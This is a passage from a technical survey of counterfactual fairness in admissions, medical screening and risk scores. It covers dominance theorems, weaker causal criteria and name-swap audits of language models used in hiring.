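Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to the idea that race or sex is a separate trait that causes all these other things. Causal models assume modularity, meaning that you can change one mechanism without changing the others. The action step in computing a counterfactual relies on this assumption.

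Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use religion to illustrate the problem. Belief in the resurrection of Christ is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, not an effect of being Catholic in the way that a broken window is an effect of a thrown rock. An individual Catholic may reject a doctrine, but if the whole religion gave it up, being Catholic would mean something different. They call such features constitutive. They argue that many supposed effects of sex are constitutive too, including the fact that more men than women apply to math departments. If men and women applied at equal rates, sex would have a different social meaning, and there would be no reason to expect it to influence admissions as it does now.

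They also argue that sex needs protection only because of these features. A college that rejected people with attached earlobes would be acting irrationally, and perhaps wrongly, but this would not be the kind of wrong that people call discrimination, because earlobes have no social meaning.

If they are right, the college can't use the causal graph to decide which variables to exclude. Suppose worse schooling is part of what it is to belong to a₁. Then the arrow from race to schooling is a mistake, and schooling is not a descendant of race. But schooling would hardly be neutral, because a policy that uses it may be acting on race itself. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want people first to describe what constitutes the category, and then to argue about which uses of it are unfair. They do not conclude that every policy that acts on race in this way is wrongful.

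Kusner and colleagues had already defended treating race and sex as causes. In their view, changing a person's race in a model is shorthand for many more specific changes, each of which might be possible although nobody could make them all at once. Silva calls the argument that race cannot be a cause because it has many components "an old favorite zombie". These replies work against the objection that nobody could carry out the change. They are less effective against Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who object that the category would no longer mean the same thing after the change, and who say explicitly that practical difficulty is not the problem.

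Another reply is to study perceived race. Researchers can send employers résumés that are identical except for the name. In a well-known experiment, résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Nilforoshan and colleagues say that studying changes in perceived race can sometimes address the difficulties with defining race as a cause.

Changing only the committee's perception of the applicant's race makes the counterfactual much clearer, but it also removes almost everything from the list of descendants, including the applicant's score. A college that never looks at race and uses a single cutoff is then counterfactually fair. The criterion reduces to blinding, the simple rule it was supposed to improve on, and the argument for a lottery no longer holds. To make the score a descendant again, the counterfactual would also have to change how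 teachers and others perceived the applicant over many years, which is far harder to imagine than changing a name on a résumé.

In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) think that the appeal to perception does not solve the modularity problem. They propose treating race as a higher-level description of social and natural facts about a person. They compare this to a bird that pecks at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson object, both the crimson and the red caused the peck, and the object could not change from red to blue without changing its shade. Similarly, a person's race cannot change unless some of the facts that constitute it change. The modeler has to state which facts these are, and others can then challenge that choice.

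For the college, this adds a second group of variables that a counterfactually fair policy may have to ignore. Schooling might be part of what constitutes race or an effect of it. Either way, it can change when race does, so a policy that relies on it will generally not be counterfactually fair.

Leavitt (2026) argues in *Which Effect of Race?* that researchers can choose between several well-defined effects of race. Each compares how the same decision maker would respond to two different people. For the all-else-equal effect, the two people have the same nonracial traits, while for the within-race effect, those traits differ as they typically do between the groups. The choice can change the conclusion. In a campaign experiment that Leavitt reanalyzed, the within-race effect showed that Hispanic voters preferred Hispanic candidates, but the all-else-equal effect showed no such preference.

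Suppose the college from the earlier example admits everyone with a score of at least 1, whatever their race. It accepts about 16% of a₀ and 7% of a₁. The all-else-equal effect of race is zero, because two applicants with the same score get the same decision. If the within-race effect uses the actual scores in each group, it is about 9 percentage points, which is the gap in acceptance rates that demographic parity forbids. The college can compute both effects without knowing what any applicant would have scored as a member of the other group, but these effects are not enough to confirm that a policy is counterfactually fair.

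## What the restriction costs the people being decided about

A college that didn't have to hold a lottery could graduate more students and admit more from a group that has had fewer opportunities (here, a₁), two goals that many colleges share.

Suppose the lottery admits a share q of all applicants, where q is between 0 and 1. The college could instead admit the same share of each group, choosing the applicants in each group who are most likely to graduate. Each group would keep its number of seats, so diversity would stay the same. More students would graduate, unless everyone within each group had the same chance of graduating.

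The college could then spend part of the gain on diversity. Moving one seat from a₀ to a₁ costs at most one expected graduate. If the better selection added G graduates, the college could move any smaller number of seats, as long as a₁ has enough applicants. It would still have more graduates than under the lottery, and more students from a₁ as well. ∎

### How far the lottery falls short in a simulated college

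Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants to their example college, which has seats for half of them. One third of the applicants belong to group a₁. An applicant with preparation M graduates with probability 1/(1 + e^(−M)) if admitted. Rejected applicants may attend another college, and for them M − 1/2 replaces M in the formula. Because the equation for scores includes the E × M term, only lotteries are counterfactually fair.

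Members of the admissions committee may disagree about how much diversity is worth. In the simulation, each member values the admission of an applicant with covariates x at

u(x) = m(x) + λ if the applicant belongs to a₁, and u(x) = m(x) otherwise

Here m(x) is the chance that the applicant would graduate if admitted, and λ is zero or any positive number. A member with λ = 1/4 would give up one graduate for four more students from a₁. A policy is feasible if it admits no more students than there are seats. The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible policies that no other feasible policy dominates.

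The best counterfactually fair policy admits each applicant with probability 1/2 and lies below the frontier. We can calculate how far below from the structural equations. The table gives expected numbers, rounded to the nearest hundred. The last column counts people who graduate only because this college admitted them.

| Policy | Students from a₁ | Graduates among those admitted | Graduates the college adds |
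|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 16,700 | 30,800 | 4,300 |
| Higher-scoring half of each group | 16,700 | 38,500 | 3,900 |
| Lower-scoring half of a₀, higher-scoring half of a₁ | 16,700 | 28,400 | 4,900 |

Admitting the higher-scoring half of each group requires cutoffs of about 59 for a₀ and 50 for a₁, and produces about 7,700 more graduates than the lottery. If the college then moved 1,000 seats to a₁, it would still have at least 37,500 graduates.

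The two cutoffs are not counterfactually fair, because a change of race would move some applicants across them. But under these equations, only about 3% of applicants would have received a different decision if their race had been different. The college would lose a fifth of its graduates by requiring exact counterfactual fairness to remove the influence of race from these decisions.

A college that cared only about graduation would require applicants from both groups to have the same minimum chance of graduating. It would therefore admit fewer than half of the a₁ applicants, so it would not beat the lottery on both goals.

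Corbett-Davies and colleagues repeated the simulation with one million applicants and seats for a quarter of them. They plotted the number of students admitted from a₁ against the class's total academic index, the sum of m(x) over admitted students. The counterfactually fair policies form a line segment, because the college can choose only the lottery's probability. The whole segment lies strictly below the frontier.

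Both simulations count every admitted student who graduates, including those who would have graduated from another college. In the 2022 equations, admission helps applicants in the middle most. It raises the chance of graduating from 44% to 56% for someone with M = 1/4, but only from 92% to 95% for someone with M = 3. If the college counts only students who graduate because it admitted them, choosing the higher-scoring half of each group is worse than the lottery.

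The direct argument still works for this goal, but it leads the college to admit different people. Within each group, the college should favor applicants for whom admission makes the most difference. In a₀, these tend to be the lower scorers, so the policy in the table's last row beats the lottery (although it would give a₀ applicants a reason to do badly on the test). The lottery is dominated whichever goal the committee has, but it has to choose a goal before choosing a replacement.

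### The dominance theorem

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that for almost every distribution, policies that satisfy counterfactual fairness or any of several related causal criteria are strongly dominated, whether or not they are lotteries.

The theorem requires the committee's utilities to be consistent, which means that all members agree on whether admitting a given applicant is better than rejecting them, and on which of two applicants from the same group is the better choice. Members may disagree when the two applicants come from different groups. The utilities in the simulation are consistent because λ adds the same amount for everyone in a₁.

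With consistent utilities, every policy on the Pareto frontier sets a utility cutoff for each group, admitting everyone in the group above it and rejecting everyone below it. If a policy breaks this rule in some group, then for some utility level t, it admits some people in that group below t and rejects others above t.

1. Let L be the probability that an applicant is in this group, below t and admitted. Let H be the probability that an applicant is in this group, above t and rejected.
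2. Multiply every chance of admission below t by 1 − H. This frees a share L × H of seats.
3. Multiply every chance of rejection above t by 1 − L. This fills a share L × H of seats, so the total number of students stays the same.
4. Every seat that moves goes from someone below t to someone above t in the same group. All committee members agree about the order within a group, so all of them prefer the new policy. ∎

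A lottery with a probability strictly between 0 and 1 violates the cutoff rule in any group whose members differ in utility. This short proof is therefore enough for the example college, without any statement about "almost every" distribution.

The general theorem also covers policies that are not lotteries, such as those that admit by age. It considers fairness conditions of the form

E[D(a′) | W] = E[D | W] for every a′

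where W is some function of the covariates that takes finitely many values. At least two of these values must be able to occur in every group, and every group must include people worth admitting. The utilities that a person would have as a member of each group must also have a joint density. Under these assumptions, for almost every joint distribution of A and the counterfactual covariates, every feasible policy that meets the fairness condition is strongly dominated.

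The proof works by comparing the number of equations with the number of cutoffs. With two groups, a policy on the frontier has two cutoffs. Fairness at one value of W gives an equation relating them, and the number of seats then determines both. Fairness at a second value of W adds a third equation, but the college has no cutoff left to adjust. That equation may hold by coincidence, but moving a little probability across a cutoff among people with the second value of W would break it.

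### What "almost every" means in infinitely many dimensions

For discrete causal models, "almost every" meant all models except a set of Lebesgue measure zero. But the distributions of continuous covariates form an infinite-dimensional space, which has no useful equivalent of volume. A ball in such a space contains infinitely many separate smaller balls of equal size. If volume does not depend on location, these smaller balls all have the same volume, so their total can be finite only if each has volume zero.

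Nilforoshan and colleagues use the theory of prevalence, which avoids this problem by looking at a few dimensions at a time. For example, it can show how rare it is for an integrable function on the interval from 0 to 1 to have an integral of exactly zero. Adding a constant c to a function f adds c to its integral, so each line of functions f + c contains exactly one function whose integral is zero, and a single point on a line has length zero.

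The line of constants is called a probe. A set is called shy if it has measure zero along every shifted copy of some finite-dimensional probe, and its complement is called prevalent. Almost every integrable function therefore has a nonzero integral. In finitely many dimensions, shy sets are exactly the sets of Lebesgue measure zero.

In the dominance proof, the probe moves probability from one side of the cutoffs to the other. The extra fairness equation fails for almost all distributions in each slice formed by these moves. Because probabilities cannot be negative, probability distributions fill only a convex part of the surrounding space. The proof therefore uses a version of prevalence for convex sets.

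### Applying the theorem to counterfactual fairness

Counterfactual fairness does not directly fit the theorem's assumptions because it conditions on all of X. X includes the protected attribute, so no value of X can occur in more than one group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that their proof technique excludes this case and refer to the lottery theorem instead.

We can still apply the dominance theorem by describing applicants less precisely. Let W record only whether an applicant scored at least 50. If a policy is counterfactually fair, then

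E[D(a′) | W] = E[E[D(a′) | X] | W] = E[E[D | X] | W] = E[D | W]

The outer equalities follow from the law of iterated expectations, because X determines W. The middle one is counterfactual fairness. Every counterfactually fair policy therefore meets the weaker condition for W, and for almost every distribution, every feasible policy that meets that condition is strongly dominated. ∎

The assumption of a joint density excludes some cases in which an exactly fair policy is on the Pareto frontier. Without the E × M term, for example, cutoffs 8 points apart are counterfactually fair and, with the right number of seats, also on the frontier. At these cutoffs, the a₀ applicant is more likely to graduate than the a₁ applicant. A committee member whose λ equals the difference between their chances would consider these cutoffs the best possible policy. The theorem does not apply because one possible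 score determines the other, so the two have no joint density.

### Applicants and patients

In the admissions example, "everyone prefers the alternative" refers to the committee. The applicants would not all agree. The lottery gives each of them a 50% chance of admission. If the college instead takes the higher-scoring half of each group, those applicants are certain to get in and the rest have no chance. An applicant with a low score, even one in a₁, could reasonably prefer the lottery.

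Medical screening is a clearer case of harm to the people being decided about, because one patient's test need not take anything from another patient. Corbett-Davies and colleagues use the example of diabetes. A test is worth taking if the risk of diabetes times the benefit of early treatment exceeds the cost of the test, or equivalently if

risk > cost of test / benefit of treatment

They take a recommended cutoff of 1.5% from earlier work, which would mean treatment is worth about 67 times the cost of a test. They estimate each person's risk from age, body mass index and race, using survey data on about 15,000 US adults. About 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of White Americans have an estimated risk above the cutoff.

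If race affected every input, the clinic could use only a lottery. The average risk is 11% for Asian Americans and 9% for White Americans, far above 1.5%, so the best lottery would screen everyone. The remaining 19% of Asian Americans and 31% of White Americans would take a test that isn't worth taking for them, and no other patient would benefit. If race did not affect age, the clinic could also use age and avoid some of these tests.

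Ignoring race is a much weaker restriction, but it also leads to worse decisions for some patients here. Asian patients have diabetes more often than White patients of the same age and body mass index. A cutoff of 1.5% on race-blind estimates therefore works like a cutoff of about 3% for Asian patients and 1% for White patients. The clinic would fail to test some Asian patients who should be tested, and would test some White patients who should not be.

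### Judging policies by their consequences

Earlier impossibility results showed that different definitions of fairness can conflict. Nilforoshan and colleagues describe their result as a conflict between definitions of fairness and social welfare. They propose including any preference for diversity in the utility function and then looking for the best policy, without first ruling out policies that fail a fairness condition. This still requires causal reasoning, since the college has to predict the effects of its decisions. They acknowledge that it is difficult to estimate these effects and to find out what people want.

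Corbett-Davies and colleagues extend this into a general case for consequentialism, the view that we should judge decisions by their outcomes. Formal fairness criteria are attractive because software can check and enforce them with little knowledge of the setting, but someone who sees only the policies that pass may never notice a better one. The researchers suggest that designers list the trade-offs openly, and point to surveys that ask the public how to balance competing goals.

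Their main case study is a program for patients with complex medical needs. The data are synthetic but closely mirror the records of about 43,000 White and 5,600 Black patients, and the program has room for about 1,000 of them. The fairness criterion, which is not causal, requires that among patients who turn out to have high medical costs, the program enroll the same share of each race.

| Enrollment policy | High-cost patients enrolled | Black patients enrolled |
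|---|---|---|
| Patients likeliest to have high costs | 758 | 205 |
| Best policy with equal enrollment rates among high-cost patients | 747 | 113 |

Equalizing the rates nearly halves the number of Black patients in the program, but it would increase the number among women aged 25 to 34. The effect of a fairness criterion on a disadvantaged group can thus depend on which population the designers apply it to.

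The case study also shows that designers can choose the wrong outcome. Medical cost is a poor measure of need. Among patients with similar predicted costs, Black patients are considerably more likely to have five or more chronic conditions, probably because they have had worse access to care. The sickest patients also don't necessarily benefit most from the program. Its estimated effect on a patient's health has a correlation of only 0.05 with the patient's current number of chronic conditions. A college faces the same problem when it decides whether to count all its graduates or only those who would not have graduated if it had not admitted them.

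The law may also rule out the better alternative. In the dominance theorem, "feasible" means only that a policy admits no more students than there are seats. Admitting the higher-scoring half of each group requires different cutoffs for different races, and in 2023 the US Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions. A single cutoff for everyone would produce more graduates than the lottery but admit fewer students from a₁.

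### Replies to the consequentialist critique

Given a causal model and a set of utilities, we can determine mathematically whether a policy is dominated. The main replies are that counterfactual fairness may not have been meant for selecting policies, and that the utilities may not include everything that matters.

Silva takes the first approach, treating counterfactual fairness as a filter on the information a predictor may use. It doesn't specify what the predictor should optimize or how anyone should act on its predictions. A college could predict first-year grades from the filtered information, then fill its seats by a fixed rule that also guarantees a minimum number of students from a certain background. Silva writes that anyone who expects the filter alone to achieve Pareto optimality has "seriously misunderstood it".

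This reply answers part of the criticism, since the dominance theorem does not apply to final decisions that need not be counterfactually fair. But the filter is useful only if it lets some information through. If we rescale a counterfactually fair prediction to lie between 0 and 1, it satisfies the same averaging equation as a policy. At the example college, the prediction must then be the same for every applicant, so the college cannot use it to rank them. It is often impossible to tell from data whether real colleges are in this position.

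Silva also questions whether we should take the outcome as given. A business owner may have a higher risk of defaulting on a loan because the local community is prejudiced. A fair prediction does not remove that risk, and approving the loan could leave the owner in debt. Silva suggests that institutions could share the burden of failure. Governments or charities could cover some of the losses, and a demanding university program could make it easy for struggling students to transfer to one that suits them better. A consequentialist could support these measures. They would change the utility of admitting or lending to each person, but a lottery would still be dominated if that utility differed among people in the same group.

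Another reply, which the critics themselves allow for, is that a fair process may be worth some loss. Corbett-Davies and colleagues write that someone might prefer a fair process on principle, or because they think it creates trust and so leads to better outcomes later. They also say that the legal, political and social benefits of ignoring race may sometimes outweigh the losses. They object that supporters of the formal definitions have often not explained the ethical reasons for them.

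Suppose a committee member thinks a counterfactually fair process is worth κ graduates. In the 2022 simulation, this member prefers the lottery to admitting the higher-scoring half of each group if κ is more than about 7,700. This preference is consistent with the dominance theorem, which covers only utilities that add up a value for each admitted applicant, because the value of the process belongs to the policy as a whole. Evidence about trust could change κ if the member values fair processes because they believe such processes create trust. If the member values the process for its own sake, the disagreement is moral. Whether the preferences of rejected applicants should count alongside those of the committee is also a moral question.

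People's judgments of fairness can also depend on what they think caused a difference between groups. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 participants to rate hypothetical systems that detect cancer in patients of two races. When participants knew that separate models for the two races were equally accurate, or knew nothing about those models' accuracy, they preferred a joint system with equal accuracy. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants often thought it fairer for the joint system to preserve the difference. They accepted the difference more readily when they attributed it to cancer being harder to predict in one group rather than to unbalanced data.

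The study was small, recruited partly through a university's engineering department and data science groups, and concerned accuracy rather than counterfactual fairness. Still, its results suggest that some disagreements that look moral are partly about facts. For example, two people with the same values could disagree about a college's cutoffs because one thinks the gap in scores reflects preparation and the other thinks the test is biased.

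## What weaker causal criteria allow

Counterfactual fairness forbids every causal path from race to the decision, applies to every set of applicants the college can tell apart, and must hold exactly. Relaxing any of these requirements allows new policies. Some relaxations let the college use test scores again, but others only allow a different lottery.

### Forbidding only some causal paths

A college may want to consider race openly, so as to admit more students from a₁, but prevent unequal schooling from distorting its test results. Path-specific fairness makes this possible by forbidding only some of the paths from race to the decision. The running example has three:

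- A → D, the direct path: the committee looks at race.
- A → E → T → D, the coaching path: schooling changes the score without changing preparation, for instance through test coaching.
- A → E → M → T → D, the preparation path: schooling changes preparation, which changes the score.

Nilforoshan and colleagues suppose that the committee objects only to the coaching path. To test a policy, they compute path-specific counterfactuals, which change race along the forbidden paths and nowhere else:

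1. Solve the model's equations with the applicant's background terms and actual race.
2. Solve them again with the new race, taking causes before effects. Wherever an equation uses a cause, insert the cause's new value if the arrow between the two variables lies on a forbidden path, and its actual value otherwise.

For the coaching path, the score equation uses the new schooling but the actual preparation, because the arrow from E to M is not on the path. The decision then uses the new score but the actual race, because the arrow from A to D is not on the path either.

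In the college's equations, moving an a₁ applicant to a₀ along this path adds 4 + M points to the score. The two a₁ applicants from earlier who both scored 50 had preparation levels of 0 and 1, so they would have scored 54 and 55. If race changed along every path, they would have scored 59 and 61.

Path-specific fairness requires the expected decision to stay the same given W, which can be all of X or a summary of it. Take W = X, and let d_a(t) be the chance of admission for a member of group a with score t. The condition is

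E[d_a(T_Π(a′)) | A = a, T = t] = d_a(t) for every a′

where T_Π(a′) is the score after the path-specific change. Both sides use the same function d_a because the decision still depends on the applicant's actual race. A college that admits 40% of a₀ and 60% of a₁ by lottery therefore meets the condition, since a different score would not change anyone's chance.

Nilforoshan and colleagues conclude instead that the college must give everyone the same chance of admission. Their proof applies the policy to both the counterfactual race and the counterfactual score, which matches their algorithm only if the committee also forbids the direct path from race to the decision. Corbett-Davies and colleagues repeat the conclusion, although the decision in their worked example also uses the actual race.

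Even so, the college still cannot use the scores. Suppose the test reports whole numbers from 0 to 100. Preparation could have any value for an applicant with a given score, so a change along the coaching path could lead to any reported score. The highest chance within a₁ must then equal an average over every score in a₁, so every score must carry that chance. The same argument works within a₀. ∎

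With this kind of test, the choice of forbidden paths has the following effect:

| Forbidden paths | Policies that pass |
|---|---|
| Direct | Any policy that ignores race, including a single score cutoff |
| Coaching | A separate lottery for each race |
| Direct and coaching | One lottery for everyone |
| All three (counterfactual fairness) | One lottery for everyone |

Separate lotteries can greatly increase the number of students admitted from a₁. In the 2022 simulation, a committee member willing to give up one graduate for four more a₁ students would admit all of a₁ and a random quarter of a₀. The college would then have about 33,300 students from a₁ instead of 16,700, and about 27,900 graduates instead of 30,800. This policy is still Pareto dominated, because admitting the highest-scoring quarter of a₀ instead would produce more graduates without reducing the number of a₁ students.

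Forbidding fewer paths helps more if the college can measure the variables on the permitted paths. Suppose it could measure preparation directly. A change along the coaching path doesn't affect preparation, so the college could admit the best-prepared applicants, even with a different cutoff for each race. Without that measurement, being allowed to use preparation helps little, because the score mixes it with coaching.

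### Conditioning on less information

Comparing averages over larger sets of people also weakens the criterion. Nilforoshan and colleagues point out that the lottery theorem no longer applies if W is a coarser summary than X.

Suppose a test has four possible scores, 1 to 4, each equally common in both groups. A change of race would leave 40% of the applicants at each score where they are and move 20% to each of the other three scores. If the college has seats for half of its applicants, its best options are:

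| What W contains | What the criterion requires | Best policy that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Race and exact score | The same chance for everyone | A lottery with probability 1/2 |
| Whether the score is in the upper half | The same average chance in each half of each group | Admit scores 2 and 4 |
| Nothing | The same average chance in each group | Admit scores 3 and 4 |

To check the middle row, let u₀ and l₀ be the average chances in the upper and lower halves of a₀, and let u₁ and l₁ be those in a₁. A change of race keeps 60% of applicants in the same half, so the criterion requires

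u₀ = 0.6u₁ + 0.4l₁ and l₀ = 0.4u₁ + 0.6l₁

Subtracting gives u₀ − l₀ = 0.2(u₁ − l₁). Starting from a₁ gives u₁ − l₁ = 0.2(u₀ − l₀). Both differences must therefore be zero, and all four averages are equal. Scores can matter within each half, but the upper half can have no advantage over the lower half on average. The resulting policy admits applicants who score 2 and rejects those who score 3. Anyone who prefers higher scores would swap those decisions, which illustrates why policies that meet these weaker criteria are usually still dominated.

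If W is empty, the criterion compares only population averages. Without confounding, this is demographic parity. The criterion then adds just one equation, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that a policy can satisfy parity and still lie on the Pareto frontier. But it protects individuals only weakly. At a college that admits applicants with scores of 3 and 4, a change of race would reverse the decision for 40% of applicants. The criterion doesn't detect these reversals because as many applicants would gain admission as lose it.

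The number of equations also matters for causal criteria that consider a different decision instead of a different race. Counterfactual predictive parity requires that among rejected applicants, the share who would have graduated if admitted be the same in each group. This is one equation, so a policy on the frontier can sometimes satisfy it. No frontier policy can do so if the chances of graduating follow beta distributions that differ only in their means, with a lower mean in a₁. Counterfactual equalized odds imposes two equations, because it requires equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate if admitted and equal rates among those who would not. For almost every distribution, the policies that satisfy both are dominated.

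### Matching the attribute's effect on the outcome

In *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification*, Beigang (2020) argues that a fair prediction may sometimes depend on a protected attribute. Suppose a government predicts people's accident rates from their driving ability and uses the predictions to decide who gets a license. A severe visual impairment reduces driving ability, so the prediction for someone who has one would have been different without the impairment. This violates counterfactual fairness, but few people would object to the prediction.

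Beigang draws on Eidelson's account of wrongful discrimination, in which one way to wrong people is to fail to treat them as individuals. An example is a landlord who expects an applicant to miss rent payments because of their religion, and ignores the applicant's secure job and good references. On this view, an attribute may influence a prediction only as far as it is relevant to what one is predicting. Beigang calls the resulting criterion causal relevance fairness:

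effect of A on the prediction ≤ effect of A on the outcome

Both effects are counterfactual and are defined for people with the same covariates. If the attribute has no effect on the outcome, the criterion allows it none on the prediction, which is the same requirement as counterfactual fairness. The formal definition uses signed effects, so it works as intended when the attribute makes the outcome more likely, as impairment does with accidents. In other cases, one has to compare the sizes of the effects.

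Causal relevance fairness would let the college use test scores to predict graduation. In the 2022 equations, about 48% of a₁ applicants who scored 50 would graduate if admitted, compared with about 69% if they had been members of a₀. The college's best prediction from race and score would rise by about the same amount. But if the college admitted only applicants whose predictions were above a cutoff, changing race could raise some applicants' chance of admission from 0 to nearly 100%. A prediction can therefore meet the criterion even if the decisions based on it greatly amplify the effect of race.

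The criterion also lets predictions reflect the effects of past injustice. If unequal schooling makes a₁ applicants less likely to graduate, the college may predict lower graduation rates for them. Beigang thinks that in most striking cases of discrimination the attribute is irrelevant to the outcome, and gives the example of ethnicity and crime, where differences disappear once researchers control for socioeconomic factors. However, this only suggests that ethnicity has no direct effect. The counterfactuals in the definition also change everything ethnicity affects. If ethnicity affects a person's income and neighborhood, and these affect crime, then ethnicity affects the outcome, and the criterion lets a prediction reflect that effect.

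### Allowing a small difference

Some researchers relax the requirement that two quantities be exactly equal. Suppose a policy may miss the averaging equation by at most e:

|E[d(X(a′)) | X] − d(X)| ≤ e for every a′

How much freedom this gives the policy depends on how much a person's actual covariates reveal about their counterfactual ones. The overlap between two probability distributions is the amount of probability they share, from 0 if they have nothing in common to 1 if they are identical. Let b be the smallest overlap between the distributions of counterfactual covariates for any two members of the same group. Let R be the largest difference in chances between any two members of the same group.

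1. Take two people from the same group whose chances differ by R. Each person's chance is within e of their average counterfactual chance, so these averages differ by at least R − 2e.
2. The shared part of the two counterfactual distributions contributes equally to both averages. The remaining probability is at most 1 − b, and chances in the other group differ by at most R, so the averages differ by at most (1 − b)R.
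3. Therefore R − 2e ≤ (1 − b)R, which gives

R ≤ 2e/b ∎

Suppose a test has two results, high and low, and a change of race would leave 70% of applicants with the same result and give 30% the other one. The counterfactual distributions for high and low scorers have an overlap of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. A tolerance of 0.02 allows a gap in admission rates of at most 0.04/0.6, or about 0.07, so the college could admit about 53% of high scorers and 47% of low scorers. It would need a tolerance of 0.3 to admit all the high scorers and none of the low scorers.

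This bound is useless for normally distributed scores, because people with extremely high and extremely low scores have almost no overlap. A tolerance for the typical error works better, so let e now be the largest root-mean-square difference permitted between the two sides of the averaging equation within each group. Suppose there is no confounding and an applicant's two scores have correlation r, where 0 ≤ r < 1. Let s₀ and s₁ be the standard deviations of the chance of admission in the two groups.

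No function of one score can have a correlation above r with a function of the other. It follows that the average counterfactual chance of a₀ applicants, given their actual scores, has a standard deviation of at most r × s₁. The tolerance adds at most e, so s₀ ≤ r × s₁ + e. In the same way, s₁ ≤ r × s₀ + e. The larger of the two, s, therefore satisfies s ≤ rs + e, and so

s ≤ e/(1 − r) ∎

| Correlation r | Largest standard deviation of d when e = 0.02 |
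|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 |
| 0.96 or more | No restriction |

The last row follows because a probability cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5. With r = 0.8, the college could give average applicants in each group a 50% chance of admission and add about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation above the group's average. With r = 0.99, it could admit about 98% of applicants who score half a standard deviation above their group's average and 2% of those who score half a standard deviation below it. Exact fairness would still require a lottery in both cases.

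Corbett-Davies and colleagues write that the spirit of their critique also applies to approximate constraints. This is true at r = 0.5, where a small tolerance gives the college little freedom, but at r = 0.99 a tolerance of 0.02 allows a policy close to a strict cutoff. The college cannot determine r from records of race and scores, so it cannot tell from them how much freedom it has.

A designer can also treat fairness as one goal among several instead of fixing a tolerance in advance. In *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for policies that balance the value of the decisions against unfairness in both the decisions and their results. They include results because equal decisions can have unequal effects. A job training program might admit two groups at the same rate, but members of one group might drop out more often because they lack transport or have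 children to care for. In data on Belgian car insurance and an entrepreneurship program, their method did better on both kinds of fairness than competing methods, with a modest loss of revenue. Their main theory uses a criterion equivalent to blinding, and they leave counterfactual fairness to an appendix.

### What swapping a name can test

Many audits of language models in hiring submit the same application twice, under names that suggest different races. Like flipping A in a person's record, this tests only the direct path from the protected attribute to the decision.

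*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) ran this kind of audit on 14 language models, using over 24,000 paired postings for each. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, chose applicants with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than applicants with Black-sounding names. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favored Black-sounding names by 0.37 to 3.01 points. Among OpenAI's later models, the gap was 0.61 points in favor of Black-sounding names in 2024 and not significant in 2026.

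An average gap of zero does not prove that a model ignores names, because a change of name could help 5% of applicants and hurt another 5%. Names can also affect steps before the final choice. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examined nearly a million summaries that language models wrote of 1,073 synthetic résumés under different names. It separated résumé facts from evaluative language and found most of the name-related bias in the evaluative language. A recruiter who read only the summaries could be influenced by the name without seeing it.

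The results also depend on how the audit signals race and records the model's response. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study of 14.8 million prompts by Tonneau and colleagues, in which changing the cue for the same group could change both the size and the direction of the measured bias. It also describes a preregistered replication by Vohra and Ravikiran, who changed only the names on applications for jobs, loans and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Having the model rank applicants instead of rating them had about as large an effect as changing the names. Removing names isn't enough to hide identity, since models can respond to dialect alone and infer demographic traits from the prose of anonymized résumés.

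An auditor needs a causal model to test the indirect paths as well. In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025) give the example of a bank that rejects a woman with a salary of 35,000 and an account balance of 7,048. A conventional audit would compare her with men who have similar finances. Their method first uses a causal model to estimate the salary and balance she would have had as a man, which are 50,796 and 13,852. It then compares the bank's decisions for women with finances similar to hers with its decisions for men with finances similar to these estimates.

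In Alvarez and Ruggieri's experiments, this method found more cases of possible discrimination than the conventional audit. It found some even when the bank's model was counterfactually fair, because it compares groups of similar people instead of a single pair. Comparing groups also provides confidence intervals, which courts often want, but these intervals don't account for errors in the causal model. Alvarez and Ruggieri describe that model as an agreed view of the problem, with no ground truth to check it against. Their implementation assumes additive noise and no hidden common causes, so each applicant has exactly one counterfactual.

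### Bounds for a risk score

Rho and colleagues apply their interval method to COMPAS, a reoffending risk score. They count scores above 5 on the 10-point scale as high, and split the gap in high scores between two groups into three contributions. The direct contribution comes from the attribute's direct effect on the score. The indirect contribution comes from its effect through the charge and the number of prior offenses. The spurious contribution comes from causes that the attribute and the score share.

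| Comparison | Gap in high scores | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American minus others | 25.4 | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 |
| Over 30 minus under 30 | −20.2 | −45.1 to −3.3 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 |
| Men minus women | 6.3 | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 |

The figures are in percentage points, and the ranges are 95% intervals that reflect both the limited data and the variety of causal models that fit it. The intervals are not guaranteed bounds, because the method samples models from a prior distribution. When several models fit the data equally well, the prior can affect the interval even in a very large dataset.

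A criterion that conditions only on sex could miss effects that run in opposite directions in different groups of women. The interval for the average indirect effect of sex includes zero. But among women facing misdemeanor charges with at most two prior offenses, being a man would have raised the chance of a high score by 8 to 47 percentage points. Among women facing felony charges with more than two priors, it would have lowered the chance by 2 to 41 points. Both intervals exclude zero, so they are evidence that the scores violate counterfactual fairness, which conditions on the charge and the priors.

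For age, the answer depends on which causal paths are forbidden. Age's direct contribution is negative, so the score itself appears to favor older defendants. But being over 30 also raises the chance of a high score by 5 to 24 percentage points through prior offenses.

For race, Rho and colleagues conclude that COMPAS is counterfactually fair despite the 25-point gap. Their conclusion follows directly from their causal graph, which has no directed path from race to the score. They obtained the graph from a search algorithm and background assumptions. Because the graph sets both causal effects to zero, the spurious contribution must equal the observed gap, and its narrow interval adds no evidence that the graph is right. Rho and colleagues still consider the gap unfair, because an algorithm could use or infer something like a defendant's zip code and so disadvantage African Americans.

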